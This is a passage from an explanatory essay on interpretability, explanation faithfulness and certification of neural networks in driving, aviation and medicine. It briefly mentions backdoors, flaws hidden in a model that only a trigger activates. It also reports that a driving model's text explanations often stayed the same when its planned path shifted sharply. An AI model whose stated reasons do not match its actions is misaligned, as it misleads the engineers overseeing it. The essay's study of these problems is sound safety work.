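A structural causal model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an equation that computes each variable from the ones pointing to it. For the emergency brake, arrows might run from low sun to image contrast, from contrast to the detector's confidence, and from confidence to braking. Engineers can draw the arrows from what they know, or an algorithm can infer them from data by testing which variables are still related after it accounts for the others. The model then predicts what would happen if somebody set one variable to a chosen value.

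Some driving models generate text explanations of their decisions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) describes a ten-billion-parameter model that plans a path of 64 points ten times a second. Alongside the path, it writes a "chain of causation" that gives an action, a target and a reason.

Sparse dictionary learning examines the network's internals. A network represents each part of an image as a long list of numbers, z, and a single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The method looks for a set of directions, called atoms, that can rebuild every list from just a few of them:

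z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the atoms, and most of the coefficients x are zero for any one input. An atom might respond to painted stripes, but a person has to work that out by looking at the images that activate it.

| Method | What it returns | What it might show about the missed mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A ranked list of inputs | Low height counted most against "pedestrian" |
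| Saliency map | A coloured picture | The van affected the result more than the person did |
| Counterfactual | A changed input | The network detects the same mechanic standing up |
| Structural causal model | A diagram of causes, with the size of each effect | Kneeling lowers confidence, which keeps the brake off |
| Chain-of-causation text | A short statement | "Continue, because the lane is clear" |
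| Sparse dictionary | A set of atoms and a record of where each is active | The atoms that usually respond to legs were inactive |

### Matching the output to the clause

Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria covering seven stages of a driving system's life from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, a guidance document on assuring machine learning. They then scored six methods against these criteria: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals, chain-of-causation text, structural causal models and causal tracing. They did not score sparse dictionaries. For each criterion, a method gets 2 points if its type of output can satisfy the criterion, 1 if it can do so in part, and 0 if it cannot, regardless of how well the method is implemented.

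Hazard identification has four criteria. The output should contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, put a number on the effect, control for confounding (a third factor that produces a misleading link between two others), and list the triggering conditions. A structural causal model scores 2 on each, or 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, counterfactuals, scores 3. The gap is therefore

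(8 − 3) / 8 = 0.625

or 62.5 per cent. Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30 per cent, and three stages qualify:

| Stage | Lead of the best causal method over the best other method |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 62.5% |
| Incident investigation | 50% |
| Data management | 50% |
| Safety requirements, verification, runtime monitoring | None (tied) |
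| Model development | None (the text explanations score higher) |

The structural causal model satisfies 16 of the 19 criteria and partly satisfies the other three, while Grad-CAM fails 14. None of the three verdicts depends on a single score, since lowering any one score by a step still leaves gaps of at least 33 per cent. However, SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention maps dominate current practice in the two surveys of explanation methods for self-driving cars that the researchers consulted, and causal models do not appear in either survey at any stage.

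The result depends heavily on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the definition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if somebody changed one of them. If a detector misses more people in pictures with umbrellas, that is an association. Finding out whether the umbrellas or the rain causes the misses requires an intervention, such as photographing the same people with umbrellas on a dry day. Under this definition, SHAP and Grad-CAM can show only associations. An engineer who reads "cause-and-effect chain" as a well-reasoned account of what went wrong would not need Pearl's methods.

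Some of the criteria also nearly predetermine which method does best. One requires a directed path, which a diagram of arrows contains by definition. The criterion on confounding turns an advantage of causal Bayesian networks into a test for every method, although ISO/PAS 8800 lists these networks only as one of several optional techniques. "Causal methods" here mostly means one method, because causal tracing fails a criterion at two of the three stages. The distinction between association and intervention is also unclear. Covering part of an image and running the network again is an intervention on the network's input, although it reveals nothing about causes outside the network, such as the weather.

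The four researchers all work for NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves. NVIDIA also supplied the data and the driving system for their experiment. The scores do not obviously favor the company, since the text explanations from its driving system fail seven criteria. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring blind, and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

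### The right kind of object with the wrong contents

The experiment tested SHAP, a structural causal model and text explanations on 1,996 real driving clips. The researchers disturbed the images in seven ways, at several strengths, which gave 40 versions of each clip including the clean one. They measured how far the planned path moved. An algorithm built the causal model from these data on ten random splits, drawing an arrow between two variables only where a test found a statistically significant link.

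At the strict threshold of 0.01, the diagram showed brightness, darkness and noise affecting the path in all ten splits, but never included fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Relaxing the threshold to 0.05 added fog, but the other three were still missing at 0.10. Yet a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. The researchers attribute the omissions to the statistical test, which performs poorly with small effects and with columns of data that are mostly zeros. They are probably right, but a reviewer who trusted the diagram would have concluded that rain does not affect the path.

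Results were worse for incident investigation. A learned diagnosis that tried to infer the root cause from later signals was right 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for always naming the most common cause. Incident investigation is one of the stages where only causal methods qualify under the scoring, so for now the qualifying method cannot do the job on this system.

SHAP had some practical value, although the scoring rules it out for this purpose. The researchers looked at "silent" failures, where the end of the planned path moved by more than a metre but the text explanation stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five factors in 52.9 per cent of the cases they could match. In one case it missed, a change in brightness moved a car's planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and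 the causal model's own analysis identified a symptom further down the chain. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method of the wrong type can still be used as a screen to suggest where to look.

The text explanations were not a reliable warning that a disturbance had changed the planned path. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the path moved most, by more than 14.76 metres, the text changed at all in only 48.4 per cent. In the rest, the system gave the same reason for a very different route.

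### How to test whether an explanation is true of the model

The causal model lacked what is usually called fidelity, or faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model it explains does. An explanation without fidelity is not a rationale, though it may still be what ISO/IEC calls a justification.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that remain the usual starting point. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned parameters are replaced. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both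 tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures, gave the same map however much of the network they randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

The experiment also showed that a reviewer can tell little by eye. With the integrated gradients method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the positive and negative values in the map were already scrambled.

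Failing these tests is a bad sign, but passing them shows only that the saliency map depends in some way on the model's parameters. Whether a method fails may also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Cima and colleagues, writing for EASA, took the 2018 results as a warning that explanations can create a false sense of understanding.

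More direct tests alter the image. In a deletion test, the researcher removes patches in the order of importance given by the map and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans and found that the result depends on how the patches are removed. The score is the average confidence over the whole process, so lower is better. When they painted patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, which makes the map look barely better than a random order. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's own calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. Black squares probably disrupt the network's output wherever they appear, because its training images contained none. The study is small, with 116 test scans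 and a classifier that was right 57 per cent of the time, but the problem is general. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as a condition of faithfulness, that the model's training covered the kind of altered input used in the test.

A second difficulty is that valid tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three measures are easy to illustrate. *Sufficiency* is the drop in confidence when only the highlighted part of the input remains, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the highlighted part disappears, and a large drop is good. Suppose the pedestrian detector is 90 per cent confident about a picture of two people on a zebra crossing. One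 explanation highlights the person on the left, the other the painted stripes:

| Highlighted part | Confidence with only this part | Sufficiency (drop) | Confidence without this part | Comprehensiveness (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the left | 50% | 40 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Stripes | 10% | 80 points | 50% | 40 points |

An explanation that highlights the person scores better on sufficiency, while one that highlights the crossing stripes scores better on comprehensiveness. Neither score is wrong, but a safety engineer needs to know that the model relies on the stripes, because most people who step into the road do so where there are none.

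Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the letter in which an American lender must explain why it refused credit. EASA has not specified a measure for its objective that explanations be valid, so an applicant could choose one on which its explanations score well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether the contributions assigned to the inputs add up to the change in the output. SHAP passes this test by construction, as in the example where contributions of 50 and 30 points made up the rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

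Good tests also need controls. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examined models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Such models often come with a heat map of their "attention", the weights with which they combine parts of the image. The researchers hid 256 patches one at a time and measured how much hiding each one changed the answer. For three versions of one model, the correlation between attention and influence was between −0.05 and −0.17, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. A different model had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so the image had hardly any influence to explain. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations were close to zero.

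Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether their checks could recognise a good map by running the location checks on two conventional X-ray classifiers, using outlines drawn by radiologists as the reference. Both classifiers passed. A team assessing a landing aid could similarly test its explanation method on a second network deliberately trained to rely on perimeter roads. If the method does not reveal that reliance, then finding no such reliance in the real network is only weak evidence that there is none.

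### Looking inside a runway network

Valentin and colleagues come closest to using these methods on a component that an aviation authority might review. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in an image that an earlier stage is assumed to have cropped around it. Other software would then calculate the aircraft's position. Errors of more than two pixels can shift that position by hundreds of metres. On test images, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4 pixels.

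The network is a vision transformer that divides the picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A last step with only about 1,500 parameters turns these descriptions into corner positions. This step is deliberately small so that nearly everything the network has learned about runways must be in the patch descriptions. Valentin and colleagues used K-SVD, an established algorithm for sparse dictionaries, to break the descriptions down into 512 atoms with at most eight active per patch, which reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation.

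Valentin and colleagues then separated "content" from "style". Their images came from four sources (a flight simulator and three providers of satellite or aerial views) that show the same task with different colours and textures. They scored each atom by dividing the standard deviation of its four activation rates, one per source, by their mean. A low score means that the atom is active about equally often in all four sources. An atom active in 2 per cent of patches from every source scores 0, while one active in 8 per cent of patches from the simulator and nowhere else scores 1.73. They classed the lower-scoring half of the atoms as content and the other half as style. In the examples they display, content atoms respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style atoms respond to features such as rendering faults.

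To find out which kind the output relies on, they gave each atom d a score:

score = ‖W d‖ × (mean size of the atom's coefficient)

W contains the parameters of the last step, so the score combines how strongly that step responds to the atom with how often and how strongly the atom is active. Content atoms received 82 per cent of the total, and style atoms received 18 per cent.

This is decent evidence that the network does not depend mainly on the quirks of a single image source, but weaker evidence that it relies on the runway. A perimeter road that runs beside the runway in all four sources would also produce a content atom, so a network that relied on the road could score just as well. Valentin and colleagues make the same point about clear skies. They also trained a second network from scratch, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels and still placed 80 per cent of its reliance on content,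 so the share did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. It is also not obvious that 50 per cent is the right baseline, because the score favours atoms that are active often, and content atoms may be more common. An untrained network would have been a useful control.

The reliance score is also calculated rather than measured by experiment. Valentin and colleagues did not remove the style atoms to see whether the corners moved, and they leave that test for later work. Calculated scores can mislead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 dictionary features with the effects of altering those features. The scores had a correlation of under 0.3 with the size of the effect and no reliable relation to its direction. The plain weights of a linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41,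 which is mildly encouraging for a score based on W.

The atoms themselves may also owe more to the algorithm than to the network. Most of the evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, a newer way of learning dictionaries, and from language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. The runway atoms may therefore not be the right ones, even though they reproduce 90 per cent of the variation. The fourth design, which strictly limits the number of active atoms, recovered 43 per cent. K-SVD has such a limit too, and its problem should be easier, because Valentin's dictionary is only a third larger than the descriptions it breaks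 down, compared with 32 times larger in the artificial test.

Randomisation checks give similar reasons for caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that atoms from trained and random language models received similar scores for understandability. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on human labels distinguish trained dictionaries from untrained ones, but some other scores do not. Labelling the markings and roads in a set of runway images would therefore be a sensible next step.

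A certification file that identifies one atom as "threshold markings" also relies on that atom reappearing if somebody repeats the analysis. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that rerunning a sparse autoencoder on a vision model with a different random start can replace about half the concepts, but that older dictionary methods are more stable. Stability may depend on what one counts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that individual features often fail to reappear, but the groups of directions they belong to do return. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a newer method whose dictionaries keep more of their structure from run to run. Valentin and colleagues list stability after retraining among the properties still to be shown.

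They also turned the dictionary into a runtime check. In its guidance, EASA expects some systems to form their own "situation representation", and the check tests whether the network's representation contains enough of what the network normally relies on. It starts by assuming that the image is unusable. Each active atom from a selected set can only raise the probability that the network can handle the image. With 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 per cent of them content atoms, the check reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means it scores a random usable image higher than a random unusable one 96 per cent of the time.

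The test data were artificial, with usable images cropped to include the runway and unusable ones cropped from the same pictures to leave all four runway corners out of the frame. The test therefore showed that the check can detect whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than detecting whether the network has misread a visible runway. Images of a wet runway with the sun straight ahead would make a better test. High accuracy also does not prove that the atoms mean anything. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of each dictionary at random values, the resulting dictionaries predicted concepts in text almost as well as fully trained ones (0.69 against 0.72). A reliable alarm can be useful to an airline regardless of how it works, but an assessor should not treat its success as proof that anyone understands the network.

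### Whether keeping records makes a model interpretable

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* that nobody can verify a requirement that a model be interpretable, because there is no agreed measure of interpretability. They propose breaking the requirement down into smaller ones about provenance, the recorded history of the data and the model. A typical one, which an assessor can check quickly, is that the development pipeline shall save the training dataset.

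Vonderhaar and colleagues tried this on two small models. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They required the training and test data, the preparation steps and the resulting formula to be saved. Following these records in a spreadsheet, they removed the empty entries, rescaled the data, fitted the line and got the same formula. The second was a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. For this model, they also required the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations, which show, for example, what change in age, education or working hours would alter the prediction. They concede that they could not simulate the classifier from its records, but hold that the counterfactuals map its behaviour well enough to verify the requirement.

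The regression was interpretable even without the saved records, because a person can apply its formula by hand. The records made it reproducible. Any insight into the classifier came from the counterfactuals, but the requirement was only to save them, so a file of false explanations would meet it.

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Vonderhaar and colleagues define interpretability as insight into patterns in the data and explainability as insight into the model, so records about data seem closer to the goal. But a list of training images is not insight into them. If the makers of the pedestrian detector kept perfect records, an investigator could learn that only a dozen of the million photographs showed somebody kneeling. That would be a valuable clue to why the detector missed the mechanic, but the investigator would still need to experiment on the network to show that the shortage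 was the cause.

Provenance is better understood as a form of transparency. It meets EASA's demands for traceable data and version control, but it does not show whether the network relies on perimeter roads, which is what the certification specialist asked.

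## The arguments for and against requiring interpretability

No standard or law described so far requires a learned component to be interpretable. EASA asks only for explanations of a network that may itself stay opaque. Some researchers want a stricter rule for high-risk uses, and so does the European pilots' association. The argument for such a rule goes as follows:

1. No set of tests can cover every input that a learned component will meet.
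2. A component can pass its tests for the wrong reasons, and it will then fail where those reasons no longer hold.
3. People who inspect how the component works can discover this before it hurts anyone.
4. High-risk uses should therefore require components that people can inspect.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion depends on whether a cheaper method, such as testing the component in a new setting, would find the same flaws, and on whether inspectable components perform well enough.

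### Passing tests for the wrong reason

Tests leave most inputs untried, in ordinary software as well as in machine learning. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Testers try far fewer because they make two assumptions: that a result for one input holds for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable errors. A certification expert described these assumptions as one of 15 specialists interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI). Neither assumption is safe for a pedestrian detector, because nobody knows which images the network treats alike and no programmer wrote its decisions. A gap in the tests is therefore more worrying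 for a learned component than for a written program.

A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays is a well-documented case of passing a test for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC (the same measure as the runway check's AUROC) was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

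The network could have used the hospital as a clue. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. Another network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two hospitals.

To check whether the clue mattered, the researchers put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two:

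| Patients with pneumonia | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Anyone choosing among these networks by their scores at the first two hospitals would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, but the steep rise at the other two hospitals is hard to explain without the clue. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar pattern. Its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, even when all the training data came from a single region. These results support the second premise well.

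### Whether inspection would have found the clue

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She writes that the issue with the pneumonia network "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one.

Heat maps can miss some of the clues a network relies on. Zech and colleagues drew them for the network that identified hospitals from X-rays, and the maps successfully picked out a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But the token was only one clue among many. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, so a heat map could not show a single cause. Another network could tell Mount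 Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The two used different makes of scanner, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the third premise more directly. They trained models that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then asked whether explanations would reveal it to a user who did not know what to look for. They tried feature attribution, rankings of influential training examples, and concept activation, which measures how far a named idea such as "striped" affects the output. All three were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also raised false alarms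 about cues that the model did not use. An engineer who already suspects that a landing aid relies on perimeter roads can design a check for that, but the argument for requiring interpretability depends on inspection revealing flaws that nobody suspects.

Inspection seems to work better when the display uses concepts the viewer already has. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic while a display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. The controllers saw that one agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the speed difference was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They could therefore diagnose the misjudgement as well as notice it. These were early evaluation sessions, so they show that diagnosis is possible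 but not how often it succeeds. Air traffic also suits this kind of display because it consists of separate aircraft that can be marked, whereas a network that reads pixels has no ready-made list of objects to mark.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, accept that interpretability research often has little practical impact. But they point out that ordinary tests detect failures without explaining them, and they doubt that such tests could find a backdoor, a flaw deliberately hidden in a model that only a particular trigger activates. The risk of missing a backdoor is a good reason to inspect the internals of a network from an untrusted supplier. For accidental flaws like the hospital clue, testing on data from a new place is a strong alternative.

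### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use models they can follow directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched a network perfectly would be equivalent to the network, she argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the network 90 per cent of the time, the user cannot tell which ones to distrust. An explanation can also predict the outputs correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, it might attribute a prediction of reoffending to race when the model uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

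She suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes a much stricter rule to her, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That is close to impossible to prove, and according to the paper, black boxes would rarely if ever qualify.

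How much of a drawback these rules would have depends on whether interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, and her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors into account. A model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from a Florida county. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. There, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, while interpretable models helped the team correct the data and improve the results significantly. Interpretable models could well be similarly accurate at estimating a car battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature.

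Cameras are harder. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage with images, and that interpretability is difficult to define for them. Her counterexample is a prototype network, which adds a layer that stores parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and computes

score for a species = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

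where each s is a similarity and each w is its weight. The explanation lists these similarities, so it describes the calculation that the network actually performed. Rudin reports that such networks are "approximately as accurate" as the ones they came from.

This is weak evidence for safety-critical perception. Approximately equal accuracy may be good enough for identifying sparrows, but a pedestrian detector whose detection rate falls from 99.5 to 99 per cent misses twice as many people. Prototype networks are also interpretable only in their last step, because an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities. An assessor could see that part of a picture matched a stored example of a runway threshold, but not whether the painted stripes or the grass beside them produced the match.

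Rudin also argues more generally that because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes one that people can understand. She presents this as a theory. It is plausible for predicting reoffending, where simple models do well, but less so for image data, where no known simple model performs nearly as well as a deep network. Rudin is right that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but she has not shown that there is none in perception, where safety engineers most want to use networks.

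### Accepting results without reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the main argument against requiring interpretability. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) summarises his view that doctors often cannot say why a treatment works, and that medical decisions are commonly "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Evidence that a treatment works matters most. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. If an opaque model is more accurate, refusing to use it could lead to avoidable deaths. One of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed added that people justify their decisions afterwards and often do not know their real motives, so demanding true explanations holds AI to a standard that no human could meet.

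The comparison with medicines is fair only if the evidence is equally good. Drug trials assign patients at random, which removes accidental clues like the choice of hospital, and regulators watch for side effects after approval. The pneumonia network had excellent test results, but they came from unrepresentative hospitals, so London's own emphasis on evidence would be a reason to reject it until it had passed tests elsewhere. Testing enough to detect very rare failures may be infeasible. The comparison with human experts also has a weakness, because different drivers make different mistakes, whereas every car with the same frozen model will miss the same kneeling mechanic.

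Other replies appeal to values besides accuracy. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explanations. That argument is persuasive for a patient who has lost a hospital bed to someone else, but it has little bearing on an emergency brake, since a pedestrian mainly needs the car to stop. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) also defends interpretability against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice".

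### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A requirement could still be worthwhile if explanations helped operators notice when a model was wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with respiratory failure in an online survey. Chance determined whether the AI's predictions came with heat maps. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own, and that the AI changed their accuracy as follows:

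| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model biased to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. The explanations were therefore accurate about the model, yet clinicians still followed its advice. Fidelity to the model, the main concern in choosing an explanation method, was not enough to protect them.

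Other experiments suggest that explanations mostly make people more willing to agree with an AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI without a meaningful gain in accuracy. With the persuasive versions, fewer participants outperformed the AI.

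Specialists often gain little from explanations beyond what the prediction gives them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review rated only 15.7 per cent of its studies as having a low risk of bias, so favourable results elsewhere deserve some suspicion. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice with an explanation influenced 86 intensive-care doctors no more than the advice alone.

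Rudin's preferred kind of model may have the same problem. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, gave ten clinicians a prototype network that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw its prototypes. The second improvement was too small to distinguish from chance with so few clinicians, and some did worse with the prototypes. The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days. The clinicians had not trained to estimate age by eye, so they may have had little basis for judging the prototypes.

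*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The paper also suggests ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making users record their own judgement before they see the AI's, but emergency braking leaves no time for that step.

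In all these experiments, people judged one case at a time, often quickly. Engineers preparing for certification can spend weeks on a network, altering its inputs and comparing thousands of outputs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on an operator with a heat map as a safeguard than against EASA's objectives on explanations for developers.

### When a mandate would exclude the safer system

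Suppose an opaque pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in tests, and an interpretable one misses 3. Over a million encounters, that is 1,000 misses against 3,000. Suppose also that the opaque detector may have a hidden flaw that would raise its misses to 20 in 1,000, and that inspection has ruled out such a flaw in the interpretable one. If the probability of the flaw is p, the opaque detector's expected number of misses is

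1,000 × (1 − p) + 20,000 × p

This reaches 3,000 when p is about 10.5 per cent. Requiring the interpretable detector reduces deaths if p is higher than that and increases them if it is lower. Much of the dispute is about p, which nobody knows how to estimate well. Successful tests in new places lower the estimate, while finding shortcuts in similar networks raises it.

Rudin's first rule bans a black box only if an interpretable model does equally well, which appears to avoid this choice but requires somebody to compare the two. Ordinary tests can overstate the opaque model's accuracy. In the pneumonia experiment, the network with the strongest hospital clue scored 0.899 at the hospitals that supplied the training data, against 0.739 for the network without the clue. A fair comparison needs data from places that supplied no training data to either model. Her weaker rule, which only requires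 companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, fits safety standards better. It would exclude no system, and it would show assessors roughly how much accuracy they gain by accepting an opaque one.

### Pilots, regulators and certifiers

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, favours a strict requirement. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation, including air traffic control and maintenance, if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This wording could allow a network whose inputs and outputs are recorded well enough for investigators to track, even if they cannot understand its processing. The ECA also wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system, and says that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. Taken literally, equal standards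 would exclude neural networks wherever DO-178C requires traceable code.

EASA is more lenient than the ECA. In its 2024 concept paper, it asks applicants to add another layer of protection if explanations and learning assurance leave too much risk. Daedalean's landing aid is unsuitable if the ECA means that people must understand the network itself, but EASA could accept it in good visibility, where the pilot can check the guidance.

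A middle position is to require interpretability only of systems that act on their own. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. Under this position, human supervision is the main safeguard for the other systems, and the Michigan experiment is a reason to test it before relying on it.

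Certification experts disagree too. In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed people from their own professional networks in German-speaking countries, so the results show a range of informed opinion but not how common each view is. One group expected explanation methods to have little influence on certification, either because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because the methods cannot cope with complex models. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that the methods find defects early and should count as a small part of the evidence, alongside tests and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. This is a serious problem for a mandate, because assessors would have no objective way to decide whether a product had passed.

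Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 already recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software, to show that its decisions depend on relevant data and not on artefacts, and that a team can make this a pass/fail criterion. Two of their interviewees identified a difficulty with using such an analysis as evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct, and an explanation method can produce false evidence without anyone intending to deceive. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would need enough expertise to check how manufacturers produced them.

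## Proof: what formal verification of neural networks can show

The argument for requiring interpretability starts from the premise that no set of tests can cover every input. A mathematical proof can, within limits. Formal verification of a network means proving that for every input in a stated set, the output has a stated property. If N is the network, X the set of inputs and P the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

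for every x in X, N(x) is in P

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that every input in a set X produces an output in a set P. For a collision-avoidance system, X might be every combination of speeds and angles in which another aircraft is directly ahead, and P every output except "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside P), or run out of time without a result. Engineers have to define X and P mathematically, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside X or requirements that P doesn't express.

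### A two-neuron network by hand

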